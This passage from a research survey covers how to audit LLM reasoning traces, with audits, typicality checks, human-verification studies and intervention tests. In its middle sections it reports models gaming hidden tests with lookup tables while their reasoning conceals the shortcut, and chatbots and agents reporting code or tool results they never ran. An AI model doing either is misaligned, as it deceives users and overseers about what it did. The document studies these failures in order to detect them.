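In the rule tasks, a trace that fails an audit is much more likely to end in a wrong answer. Some traces with the wrong number of evaluation steps still end in the right answer, probably because the skipped criterion would not have added a point, as with the respiratory rate in the example.

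In the formula tasks, almost half the traces failed the arithmetic audit, and it made no difference to accuracy. The reason is that the audit and the benchmark use different standards. The audit requires the two sides of a calculation to be exactly equal, while the benchmark accepts any result within a tolerance. For the man of 51 whose creatinine had risen to 2.0 mg/dL, the formula gives

$$\frac{(140 - 51) \times 49}{72 \times 2.0} = 30.2847\ldots$$

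The formula audit fails a model that rounds to 30.3, even though the benchmark's 5% tolerance accepts anything between about 28.8 and 31.8. The audit therefore counts rounding together with serious errors, such as GPT-4's 142 instead of 128 for LDL cholesterol. Applying the benchmark's tolerance to the audit would separate the two. Scores in rule tasks have to match exactly, so an error of one point makes the answer wrong.

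Even the useful audits miss most wrong answers. About 57% of the model's answers in the rule tasks were wrong. Traces with the wrong number of evaluation steps made up 14% of the total, and 79% of these had a wrong answer, so the audit flagged

$$\frac{0.14 \times 0.79}{0.57} \approx 19\%$$

of the wrong answers. The other four fifths came from traces that evaluated the right number of rules. Passing an audit is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, and Leng and colleagues compare it to passing a set of software tests that covers only part of a program.

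The audits gave similar results for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Its traces had the wrong number of evaluation steps in 15.8% of the rule tasks, and its accuracy was 18% on these and 43% on the rest. Only 1.6% of the traces from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed this audit, but its accuracy was just 31%, because it wrote the right steps in the right number and then got their values wrong. Ranking the two models by this audit alone would put Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first, even though Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more accurate overall.

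Ordinary code can also prevent skipped steps by controlling the sequence. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) wrote a fixed Python program for each task. The program calls a model separately for each step that needs one, so the model can't skip a step that the program calls. With DeepSeek-V3.1, this solved 81% of the formula tasks and 50% of the rule tasks. The remaining failures on the rule tasks again suggest that many of the errors are in the values.

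The researchers also had models write these programs automatically. For three of the eight benchmarks they tried, some of the resulting programs did not use the steps the designers had provided. They searched the input for text patterns and computed the answer directly, sometimes in hundreds of lines. Most of these programs worked well on new questions, but an audit that counts evaluation steps would find none in them. Kumar and colleagues leave auditing such programs to later research.

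A failed audit shows that the trace departs from the procedure but doesn't show why. If the respiratory rate is missing from the trace, the model may have lost track of which criteria it had checked, failed to find the rate in the note, or chosen a score before writing the steps. The accuracy figures also don't establish that the skipped rule caused the wrong answer, because a score with many criteria gives the model more chances both to skip one and to misread a value.

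### Typicality audits

Each task needs its own structured audits, written by someone who knows in advance what to look for. A typicality audit is a statistical check that flags traces with an unusual sequence of steps. It needs only a collection of traces for the task, whose answers don't have to be marked right or wrong.

Leng and colleagues reduce each trace to its step names, as Cohen and Cohen did, and treat the names like words in a sentence. One of their simpler models estimates how likely each step is to follow the one before it. The probability of a whole trace with steps $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ is then

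$$P(s_1, \ldots, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid s_{i-1})$$

where $s_0$ marks the start. Suppose that in a collection of traces, `get_data` leads to `convert_units` 95% of the time and straight to `evaluate_rule` the other 5%, and that `evaluate_rule` always follows a conversion. A trace that leaves out one conversion is then 19 times less probable than one that is otherwise identical. The audit would rank it as unusual, although nothing in the calculation represents what a unit is.

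To test the idea, Leng and colleagues ranked the traces by probability and compared the accuracy of the least typical third with that of the most typical third. For the model they had trained, accuracy on formula tasks was 72% in the least typical third and 95% in the most typical. On rule tasks, it was 32% and 57%. The audit leaves the middle third unclassified. Dividing the traces into more groups and comparing only the two extremes gave larger differences but covered fewer traces.

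These figures come from a model that counts how often each step name occurs and ignores the order. More elaborate models did no better or only slightly better, so the order of the steps seems to add little. The number of steps may matter more. Each additional step multiplies the probability by at most one, so long traces tend to look unusual. Part of the result could therefore reflect that calculations with more steps are harder.

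On Claude Sonnet 3.5's traces, the method worked for formula tasks. With its best model, the least typical third of traces were right 54% of the time and the most typical third 87%. On rule tasks, the relationship was reversed. With a model based on sequences of three steps, the least typical traces were right 47% of the time and the most typical 33%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Leng and colleagues suggest that Claude made so many errors on these tasks that even its typical traces were often wrong.

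That explanation seems incomplete, because the audit worked for the trained model, which was right in only 43.2% of the rule tasks, not much more than Claude's 38.7%. Length may be part of the reason. A trace that skips a rule is shorter, which by itself makes it more probable, so a serious mistake in a rule task can make the trace look more typical. Anyone using a typicality audit should first test it on traces from the same model and task with known answers.

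Leng and colleagues also used typicality to decide which questions needed more samples. They took extra samples mainly for questions with an unusual first trace and chose the most common answer. With up to five samples per question, this solved 46.8% of the rule tasks in half of the test set, compared with 45.3% when every question got five samples, and it used only 55% as many samples. However, a single sample per question solved 44.2%, and the researchers don't consider the improvement over that significant. They suspect that many of these questions are too hard for the model to solve even with more attempts.

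### Whether people find more errors

Audits miss most wrong values, so a person has to find them. Long reasoning in prose is hard to check. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users complained that the texts were long and repetitive, and that they couldn't connect conclusions to premises when the model kept revising itself.

One research tool flags suspicious sentences and draws the connections between them. It has a model work out which earlier sentences each claim depends on, then checks facts by web search and logic with a solver. A trace with named inputs already lists its dependencies, so software doesn't have to guess them. In 13 reasoning texts with 1,171 checkable sentences, the tool found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating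 errors. These ratings don't show whether people found more errors with the tool than they would have by reading the text.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates check solutions to GSM8K questions. Each student saw ten solutions of four to seven steps. One was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different kind of error, such as a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

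The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four displays of the same content. The first was ordinary prose. The second was interactive prose, with buttons for moving through the steps, a summary of the numbers in the question, and a separate colour for each quantity. The third looked like a program, with one line of code-like text per step and a panel showing the current value of each variable. The fourth was a diagram in which lines connected the quantities.

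| Display | Judged correctly | Wrong step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive prose | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students using any of the three interactive displays were significantly more accurate on both measures than those reading ordinary prose. The differences in time between individual displays weren't significant. The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. Finding the wrong step is a better test, since a guess among four to seven steps is right at most a quarter of the time.

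People using the program-like display found 14 percentage points more of the wrong steps than people reading ordinary prose, but the program-like display also had the summary, the colours and the buttons. Its advantage over interactive prose, which had the same features, was less than one point. Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences among the interactive displays, so the study gives little reason to think that code-like notation itself helps people find errors. Separating the steps and keeping the numbers in view probably matters more. The paper also prints the same test statistic for its overall comparisons of judgement, error location and time, which is probably a mistake, though it gives separate statistics for the comparisons between pairs of displays.

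None of the displays ran any code. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave programmers an editor that continuously showed a running program's values next to suggestions from an AI assistant. In a study with 17 participants, this reduced over-reliance and under-reliance on the suggested code, and it made checking less mentally demanding for some types of task. Values from a real run seem useful to people who can read the program, but the study was small and doesn't establish how well a doctor or benefits officer would do.

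The students in Zhou and colleagues' study had an easier job than a doctor checking a clinical score, because all the numbers came from a few sentences, which the interactive displays kept next to the solution. Patient notes are much longer, but showing the passage behind each value beside the step that uses it could help the doctor in a similar way. Vera Zúñiga's records would allow this, though none of these studies tested whether it helps.

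## When the code does not do the reasoning

A program can run without errors, pass every audit and return the right answer even if the model found that answer some other way. The interpreter guarantees only that the output follows from the program, which is also true when the program just prints a guess.

### Guesses written as code

In the game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. Python can try every order and every operation almost instantly. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, compared how OpenAI models with access to Python played it. For the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that searched for an equation. GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, guessed equations itself and had Python evaluate them. One guess was (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, which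 is 25. (Multiplying by the 1 instead of adding it would have worked.)

GPT-3.5 did better at the game overall than the newer model. The researchers suspect that the newer model guessed more often because it was more confident in its reasoning. Telling the models to use code worked no better than telling them to use text, and sometimes worked worse, because they often wrote programs that only checked a guess.

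In *CodeSteer*, a follow-up by Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o's success rate depended heavily on the prompt. It won 11% of games when it had to reason first and then answer in code, but 88% with the standard prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building agents. In one losing answer, it wrote that (3 × 8) − (13 − 5) = 24, followed by a program that calculated the left-hand side. Running the program gives 16, which at least exposes the mistake, whereas a program that only printed the equation as text would not have. One correct solution is 5 × 8 − 13 − 3.

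These are old models, and newer ones seem to do this less, judging by Amonkar and colleagues' experiments.

*CodeSteer* checks for such programs with a script that looks for loops, searches and permutations in the code and scores its complexity. A second model receives the score and can prompt the first for a better program. Without this check, the system's average score over 37 tasks fell from 86.4 to 77.3. But complexity is only a rough guide, because a correct CURB-65 program contains no loop or search, and a long, complicated program can still return a constant that the model hard-coded.

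Hard-coded answers are also often right. Stein and colleagues' method replaced a hard-coded answer with a real computation on 1,138 questions, and accuracy on them rose by only 5.2 points. It rose by 20 points on the 200 questions where the method repaired a syntax error. Requiring a real computation can lower accuracy on questions that don't suit a program, such as judging someone's emotions. A hard-coded answer does little harm there if the reader knows that the model supplied it.

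### Changing the inputs

Suppose a model writes this function for the invented CURB-65 patient:

```
def curb65(age, resp_rate, systolic, diastolic, bun_mg_dl, confusion):
    points = [0, 0, 0, 1, 1]
    score = sum(points)
    return score
```

The function returns 2, which is correct. The five points are in the same order as NICE's criteria, and an audit would confirm that they add up. But the function never uses its inputs. The changed-input check reveals this by rerunning the program with a different value and comparing the result with what the rule gives.

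| Change to the patient | Score under the rule | Score from this program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Respiratory rate from 28 to 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Diastolic pressure from 58 to 70 | 1 | 2 |
| Age from 71 to 72 | 2 | 2 |
| Systolic pressure from 118 to 85 | 2 | 2 |

The last two changes should not affect the score, so they do not show whether the program uses those inputs. Both ages are above the threshold, and the low systolic pressure adds no point because the diastolic pressure already adds that point. If the tester first sets the diastolic pressure to 70, lowering the systolic pressure should raise the score from 1 to 2. Every input needs a test like this, because a program might calculate four criteria correctly but contain the line `urea_point = 0` for the fifth.

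The tester has to rerun the existing program with the changed values, because a model given a description of the changed patient may write a new program with a new guess. When the program contains its values as constants, as in program-aided reasoning, the tester can edit the constants. In the game of 24, a program that searches will find an equation for the new numbers, while one that checks a guess will apply the old formula to them.

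This check tests only the program, so the model could still have arrived at 2 before writing a complete and correct `curb65`. That would matter much less, because the program would return 2 anyway.

### Lookup tables that pass the tests

A program can also store the answers to particular cases:

```
def curb65(*patient):
    known = {(71, 28, 118, 58, 15, False): 2,
             (71, 30, 118, 58, 15, False): 3}
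    return known.get(patient, 0)
```

This version does use its inputs, and it gives the right score when the respiratory rate changes from 28 to 30, but it returns 0 for every patient who isn't in the table. If the model can predict which cases the tester will try, it can put them in the table, and the changed-input check can miss the problem.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) studied how training can produce such programs. They gave Google's Gemma 3 models (4 and 12 billion parameters) faulty programs to repair, showed them some of the tests the repaired program had to pass, and kept other tests hidden. They trained the models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, and based the reward only on the visible tests.

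One faulty program was supposed to decide whether a small pattern occurs in a larger grid. The prompt included eight visible tests and an instruction not to hard-code their inputs as a lookup table. After ordinary training, the 4-billion-parameter model produced written reasoning that covered empty inputs, invalid dimensions and a possible method, sliding a window across the grid. But its program compared the input with the eight known cases and returned the stored answers.

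During training, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate on visible tests rose to nearly 100%, while its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Lookup tables became more common at the same time. After ordinary training, the written reasoning almost never mentioned them. Jia and colleagues checked this with a script that searched the reasoning for lookup code and a language model that judged whether the reasoning revealed the shortcut in any form. Both methods supported this finding. The script also found almost no mentions in the larger model's reasoning.

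The researchers then changed the training so that only the reasoning text contributed directly to weight updates. When a program used a shortcut, the judge now found the shortcut in the reasoning nearly every time. A reader of the reasoning would have known about the lookup tables, but the model kept using them, and its programs still failed on new cases.

The experiment shows that a plausible explanation of a bug is poor evidence that the program fixes it. Testing the program on cases the model has never seen is a better check. A program can also fail those tests because a genuine attempt at a repair didn't work, so someone still has to read the code to find the cause. The experiment used fairly small models and a reward that favoured lookup tables, so it doesn't show how common such tables are in ordinary use.

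When a rule is written down, software can generate thousands of new patients to test the code, as in Vera Zúñiga's property-based tests, and a table is unlikely to contain them all. Programs should use some tables, such as the ones tax authorities publish, but a table whose entries match the test cases is a warning sign.

### Runs that never took place

Models sometimes claim to have run a program when no interpreter was involved. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes four conversations in which a chatbot presented invented output as the result of running code. Users noticed some of the chatbots' false claims about what they had done but did not comment on others. More often, a chatbot answered a question about algebra or a short piece of code without explaining how it got the result. These answers made no false claim about running code,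 but a user can't tell from a correct answer alone whether a program ran.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured a similar problem in agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. An agent was supposed to request a tool call, wait for the result and then answer. The share of recorded attempts in which agents reported results without executing any call ranged from 0% to 42.5%, depending on the model. These figures are lower bounds, because the detection rules catch only clear cases.

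Much of this came from the software around the models, which let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text. If the text contained a final answer, the software accepted it and ended the attempt without carrying out the request. Stopping the model after each request would probably prevent many of these cases. The rates are therefore specific to this setup, and the 13 models tested are no longer current.

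Gurram's check uses a log of the calls the software executed, rather than the model's own account. A fixed program extracts the calls and their values from the log, then compares the answer with what the correct calls should have returned. To test the log itself, Gurram repeated 10,396 recorded calls and got the same result every time.

Checking the log changes the scores considerably. Gemini-2.0-Flash, which rarely executed its tools, scored 63.4% when the test only looked for a few words from a description of the task, but 5.6% on the same attempts when the test checked the log.

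Human annotators also missed invented results. Three annotators judged whether agents had done their tasks correctly, and their majority verdict differed from the log-based check in 18 cases. In eight of these, the agent had not run any tool but described a plausible result. The annotators had little chance of noticing because they saw only short descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", not the correct values.

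For a scoring rule, the software that starts Python should record the code, inputs and output in a log the model can't edit. If a model writes "I ran the program and the score is 2" but the log has no matching entry, the model didn't run the program, even if the score is correct. If there is an entry, a reader can compare the score with the recorded output and rerun the code. A trace in the model's reply can't replace the log, because the model may have written the trace without running the code.

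### Correct programs in place of an argument

Some questions ask for more than a program can compute. Suppose someone asks whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards, and a model writes:

```
all_prime = all(is_prime(n*n + n + 41) for n in range(40))
```

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a Python program that checks those 40 cases correctly returns True if `is_prime` works. But for n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Changing the inputs or checking the log would not reveal a fault in the program, because the mistake is concluding from 40 cases that the formula always gives a prime.

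In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) call this tendency tool-induced myopia. They collected 1,679 competition-level problems where a language model judged that Python helps but isn't enough by itself. They tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without Python. GPT-5 then compared pairs of solutions with correct final answers and chose the one whose reasoning had fewer errors.

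| Model | Right without Python | Right with Python | Judge preferred the solution without Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |

Python raised accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but for five of the seven models the judge preferred the reasoning without it. For GPT-4.1-mini, solutions without Python won 58.6% to 41.4%, a difference of about 17 percentage points, which the paper's summary reports as a ratio ("up to 41.5% more often"). The two exceptions, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, also gained the most accuracy from Python, so better answers don't always come with weaker reasoning.

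With Python, the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more errors of logic and more unsupported assumptions. Their solutions also left out slightly more of the reference solutions' steps, 48.8% compared with 46.2% without Python. A valid solution can take a different route from the reference, so some of these omissions may be harmless.

The more often a model called Python, the more the judge tended to prefer the solution written without it. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues take this as a sign that heavier use of the tool makes the reasoning worse. But harder problems may also lead to both more calls and weaker arguments, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

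They also read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model, all with correct final answers, and found the problem in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). The rate among ordinary solutions is probably lower. Weaker models' solutions often contained telltale phrases such as "systematic checks show", while GPT-5 tended to replace a derivation with code results without indicating that it had done so.

A reader can check for missing reasoning by listing what the question asks for and finding the step that supports each part. If the question includes "every" or "the smallest", checking some cases isn't enough unless the solution shows why no other case matters. Similarly, a program may correctly return "not eligible" for a benefit claim, but if the claimant says they had a good reason for missing the deadline, officials still have to explain in the rejection letter why it wasn't good enough.

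Instructions can help somewhat. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints, the judge preferred the new solutions to the model's usual ones with Python in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model on pairs of better and worse solutions raised the preference to 58.2% and accuracy to 27.6%.

### Comments and names that misdescribe the code

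Even when a program does all the work and the log confirms the run, its comments and variable names can mislead, because Python doesn't check them against the code. These two lines calculate the CURB-65 points correctly:

```
# One point if the systolic pressure is 90 or below
pressure_point = int(systolic < 90 or diastolic <= 60)
age_over_65 = int(age >= 65)
```

The systolic threshold in the comment is slightly wrong, and the diastolic pressure is missing. The name `age_over_65` suggests that a patient who is exactly 65 gets no point, but the code gives them one. Someone who reads only the comment and the trace would learn a different rule from the one Python applied, and might change a correct score to a wrong one.

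Comments can also describe work that the program doesn't do. In one attempt at the game of 24, GPT-4o-mini wrote a comment that the program was trying to find a valid expression, but the code beneath it only evaluated an expression the model had already chosen.

A simple precaution is to copy the program, delete the copy's comments and replace its names with neutral ones such as `x1`. If the names are replaced consistently, the copy will normally return the same results. A reviewer can then work out from the copy which condition earns each point and compare that with the guideline before reading the original program. The original should keep its descriptive names, which also help the model write it correctly.

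## Testing whether the stated steps and values produce the answer

When a model writes a CURB-65 trace without an interpreter, it may have computed the score before writing the first line. An audit can't detect this, because it only compares parts of the text with each other. To find out whether the model used a step, someone has to run an experiment, for example by changing the step's result and checking whether the score changes.

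The hint tests of 2023 added a hint to the prompt and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. Their objection doesn't apply to tests of the steps that a trace does contain. These tests can show whether a step depends only on its stated inputs, and whether the later steps and the answer depend on the value it returned.

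### Running one step in isolation

A line such as `consistent_sports('soccer', 'baseball')` looks like a function whose output depends on its two inputs. But when the model writes the output, it can see the whole prompt and everything it has written so far. Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if this extra text makes no difference. Let $F_i$ be the name of the $i$-th step, $X_i$ its inputs and $Y_i$ its output. In general, the model draws the output from a distribution that depends on the entire trace up to that point:

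$$y_i \sim P(Y_i \mid F_{\le i}, X_{\le i}, Y_{<i})$$

Step $i$ is modular if and only if

$$P(Y_i \mid F_i, X_i) = P(Y_i \mid F_{\le i}, X_{\le i}, Y_{<i})$$

This means the step's output is conditionally independent of the earlier steps, given the step's name and inputs. The output can still vary between samples, as long as its probabilities stay the same.

If every step is modular, the model works step by step in a precise sense, but it still chooses which step comes next and what to pass to it. These choices can depend on anything in the text. For example, a model that was already going to give a low CURB-65 score could pass only the words "oriented now" to the confusion step. The step would return 0 with or without the rest of the trace, so it would count as modular.

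The test relies on a convenient feature of Program Trace Prompting. The prompt ends with a function call, which normally contains the whole question. Replacing it with a call to a single step makes the model carry out only that step. The procedure is:

1. Have the model write complete traces for a sample of questions.
2. Choose a step, such as `consistent_sports`, and run it in isolation with the inputs it had in each trace.
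3. Put the new output in place of the old one, delete everything after it, and have the model complete the trace from there.
4. Compare the new traces with the originals on the share of right answers, the number of steps and the sequence of step names.

If the step is modular, the old and new outputs come from the same distribution, so the two sets of traces should differ only by chance. Cohen and Cohen check this with significance tests, corrected for the number of steps tested.

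A model asked for one step often goes on to write the steps that might follow, so the software should keep only the first output with the right step name. Adding short example traces of the step to the prompt also helps. Interrupting a trace and having the model complete it may itself change what the model writes, so the tester also repeats the procedure without replacing any output, as a control. If the traces still change, the result for that step is unclear.

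Cohen and Cohen first checked how well their Sonnet model could run steps in isolation, using 16 steps for which a Python function could supply the right output. On average, the model got 91.0% right in isolation and 97.5% right within a full trace. The model may have been drawing on other parts of the full trace, or the unusual prompt used for isolated steps may have been harder to follow.

### A step without the input it needs

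To see what a clearly non-modular step would look like, Cohen and Cohen removed the first input of `consistent_sports`. The step then had to decide whether two sports matched after receiving only one of them, which is impossible from that input alone. The model made three mistakes in 190 questions about sport, compared with five when the step had both inputs. The missing sport was still in the trace a line or two earlier, and the model read it there.

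They then ran the broken step in isolation, where the model really could see only one sport. Its outputs agreed with the original ones 56.8% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. But when Cohen and Cohen put these outputs into the traces and had the model continue, it still answered 97.4% of the questions correctly. For the sentence "Lionel Messi hit a home run", a completed trace might look like this:

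```
sport_for('Lionel Messi')      returned 'soccer'
sport_for('hit a home run')    returned 'baseball'
consistent_sports('baseball')  returned True     (inserted)
consistent_sports('baseball')  returned False    (added by the model)
Final answer: no
```

The model often called the step a second time, with the earlier lines available, and used the second result. The average number of steps rose from 4.30 to 4.65.

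Accuracy is a poor statistic for this test because it can stay the same for at least two reasons. The model may repair the damage to the trace, or it may ignore the trace altogether. Counting the steps and comparing their order can reveal a repair.

In this experiment, a careful reader could have noticed that one sport isn't enough, but most outside influences are harder to see. In a CURB-65 trace, the step `evaluate_rule('confusion', 'oriented now')` might return 1 because the model had read "muddled last night" in the note. A reader would find the output odd but couldn't tell whether the model had misjudged the step's inputs or used another part of the note. Running the step many times in isolation would help distinguish these explanations. If it nearly always returns 0, the original 1 probably came from the rest of the text.

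### How many steps failed the test

Cohen and Cohen applied the test to steps from two groups of tasks. The algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating a Boolean expression, have a procedure that could be written as ordinary code. The language tasks, such as deciding whether a remark is sarcastic, require judgement.

| Result | Algorithmic tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Non-modular | 1 | 2 |
| Likely non-modular | 1 | 0 |
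| Unclear, because the control may also have changed the traces | 3 | 1 |
| No significant change | 2 | 23 |
| Steps tested | 7 | 26 |

The three clear failures were a step that evaluates "not" in Boolean expressions and, in a task about translation mistakes, the steps that find the mistake and name its type. The evidence for the "likely" case is weak. Its smallest p-value in the results table is 0.24 after correction for the number of tests, so a difference that large would be quite common by chance.

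Accuracy did not change significantly for any of the 33 steps, so measuring accuracy alone would have revealed no problem in any step.

Cohen and Cohen conclude that non-modular steps are rare in the language tasks. That seems reasonable for this model and these prompts, especially since they chose language steps that were prone to errors. But the test can only find evidence against modularity. The development set for the algorithmic tasks has 30 questions per task, so a weak or occasional influence could easily go unnoticed, and one that matters for one patient in a hundred probably would.

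A system can also enforce modularity instead of testing for it. If a fixed program calls the model separately for each step, as the programs by Kumar and colleagues do, it can pass on only the stated inputs, so the model can't use other parts of the case. This takes more model calls, because a trace in Cohen and Cohen's tasks averages 11 or 12 steps and each would need its own call. It can also lower accuracy if the stated inputs leave out something the step needs. For example, a doctor who reads the whole note may be right to consider "muddled last night", but a step that receives only two words of the note can't take that phrase into account.

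### Changing a value in the trace

A modular step can still be irrelevant to the answer if the model doesn't use its output. The direct way to check is to intervene by changing one value in the trace and seeing whether the rest changes with it.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, did this with a model of 1.5 billion parameters that they had trained on two tasks. The first was long multiplication, written out digit by digit with carries. The second was to find the path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down, whose numbers have the largest sum. For the grid, the trace contains the best sum for reaching each cell. If the top left corner of the grid is

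```
15   5
41  61
```

then the trace starts with 15 and 20 in the first row and 56 and 117 in the second. The 117 is the cell's own 61 plus the larger of 20 and 56.

The model's multiplication was nearly perfect when it used the written steps, but without them it had trouble with numbers of three or more digits and failed completely on larger ones. Removing the words from the multiplication traces ("carry", "digit", "add up partial results") and leaving only numbers and symbols did not reduce its accuracy, so the model evidently needed the values and not the words.

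Zhu and colleagues tested interventions on four-digit multiplications and four-by-four grids. They took a trace that the model had written, replaced one number with a random number of the same length, deleted everything after it and had the model finish. If the number had more than one digit, they kept the first digit to avoid extreme values. They calculated the answer that correct steps from the changed number would give, and counted the intervention as a success if the model's answer matched. In the small grid above, changing 56 to 59 should turn 117 into 120.

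In one multiplication, the model had to work out 8493 × 7. It started with 3 × 7 = 21, which gave the digit 1 and a carry of 2, and eventually reached 59,451. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model continued with the 4 and wrote 59,471, which is the wrong product but follows correctly from the changed carry.

In multiplication, 7,383 of 9,999 interventions succeeded (74%). The success rate for the grids was significantly higher. Zhu and colleagues sorted the 2,616 failures in multiplication by cause:

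| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The model took a shortcut and ignored the changed value | 1,291 |
| It added up the partial results incorrectly | 767 |
| A partial result didn't match the digits above it | 496 |
| Other errors, including copying mistakes | 62 |

The shortcuts occurred mostly when one of the factors was 0 or 1. For 7967 × 1000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The model correctly adjusted the next digit but then wrote the same result as before, apparently copying 7967 instead of assembling the result from the digits. Without the intervention, the digits and the result agree, so reading the trace would not reveal that some of its lines have no effect.

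The 74% figure is only a rough measure of how many values affect the answer. The changed number was sometimes the final result, in the line just before the answer, so the model only had to copy it to succeed. But a model that used a changed carry and later made an addition mistake counts as a failure, even though the carry did affect the answer.

The same test works on a simulated CURB-65 trace. The invented patient's urea is 5.355 mmol/L, which gives no point. A tester could change it to 8.355, delete the rest of the trace and have the model continue. The urea point should then be 1, the score 3 and the band "high". A urea point of 0 would mean the model had taken the value from somewhere else, probably from the BUN of 15 mg/dL in the note. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a capable model may notice that 8.355 doesn't fit the note and correct it. The tester should therefore read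 the continuation as well as count unchanged answers, to distinguish a model that writes "this should be 5.355" from one that repeats 8.355 and then awards no point.

Lanham and colleagues applied the same idea when they added mistakes to a model's reasoning, but that reasoning was in prose, and it is often unclear what should follow from a wrong sentence. When a trace has named values, the tester can calculate the expected result exactly.

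### Stepwise and skip-step reasoning

If a changed value has no effect on the answer, the model must be getting the answer from some other part of the text, most likely the question. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied when models learn to do this. They trained very small networks from scratch on problems with a single intermediate step, such as:

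```
2 × 9 − 19  →  18 − 19  →  96
```

The calculation uses arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, so −1 becomes 96. Let $e_1$ be the question and $e_2$ the intermediate step. Let $f(e_1)$ be the correct answer to the question and $f_2(e_2)$ the correct result of the step. The model's own answer is $\hat{f}_2(e_1, e_2)$, since it can see both. Its reasoning is perfectly stepwise if

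$$\hat{f}_2(e_1, e_2) = f_2(e_2) \quad \text{for all } e_1, e_2$$

and perfectly skip-step if

$$\hat{f}_2(e_1, e_2) = f(e_1) \quad \text{for all } e_1, e_2$$

In the example, both kinds of model answer 96, and their traces are identical. Now suppose that someone replaces the 18 with 30:

```
2 × 9 − 19  →  30 − 19  →  ?
```

A stepwise model calculates 30 − 19 and answers 11. A skip-step model goes back to the question and answers 96 again. Because 96 is the correct answer to the original question, marking the answers against that question would favour the model that does not use its own reasoning.

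Wang and colleagues trained their networks on two million such chains. In some, they replaced a number in the question or the intermediate step with a random one but kept the original answer. They then measured how often a network's preferred answer stayed the same when they randomly changed the intermediate step.

Networks trained without any errors became stepwise, although a skip-step network would have predicted the training data equally well. The researchers think training favours the simpler rule, and one subtraction is simpler than a multiplication followed by a subtraction. Another experiment supports this. When they changed the question so that answering it directly took three operations instead of two, the networks continued to use the intermediate step at higher error rates.

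But once the share of faulty intermediate steps passed a threshold, the networks switched abruptly to skip-step reasoning. With errors in 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps, a single network reasoned stepwise early in training, then became very uncertain whenever the question and the step disagreed, and finally relied on the question. This makes sense because the question led to the right answer about 99% of the time and the step only about 90%. The network's predictions improved throughout training, even as they depended less and less on the step it wrote.

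This could be a concern when training a model on traces of written rules. If many of the traces had faulty steps but right scores, like the one Leng and colleagues describe, the model could learn to predict the score more from the note than from the steps. Wang and colleagues' networks had only three layers and a vocabulary of about a hundred tokens, so further experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in models of ordinary size.

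### Correct answers after invalid traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, asked whether right answers come with valid traces, using a task with a well-known algorithm. The model has to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 cells. The algorithm, A*, keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each cell, it adds the distance from the start to an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and it always continues with the cell that has the lowest total. When it adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, it prints a line such as:

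```
create 1 4 c1 c2
```

This line means that the cell at position (1, 4) is one step from the start and an estimated two steps from the goal.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* trace and a correct path. They then wrote a checker that replays a model's trace line by line. It rejects the trace if a line enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, or marks a cell as finished when it isn't on the list of cells to explore. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer. The checker doesn't require the path to be the shortest.

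For comparison, they trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths but shuffled the traces, so each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. The table shows results on new mazes from the same generator as the training data. The mazes in the first three rows have no loops, and the mazes in the last two have randomly placed walls.

| Mazes | Training data | Correct paths | Valid traces among these |
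|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Paths only | 10.0% | – |
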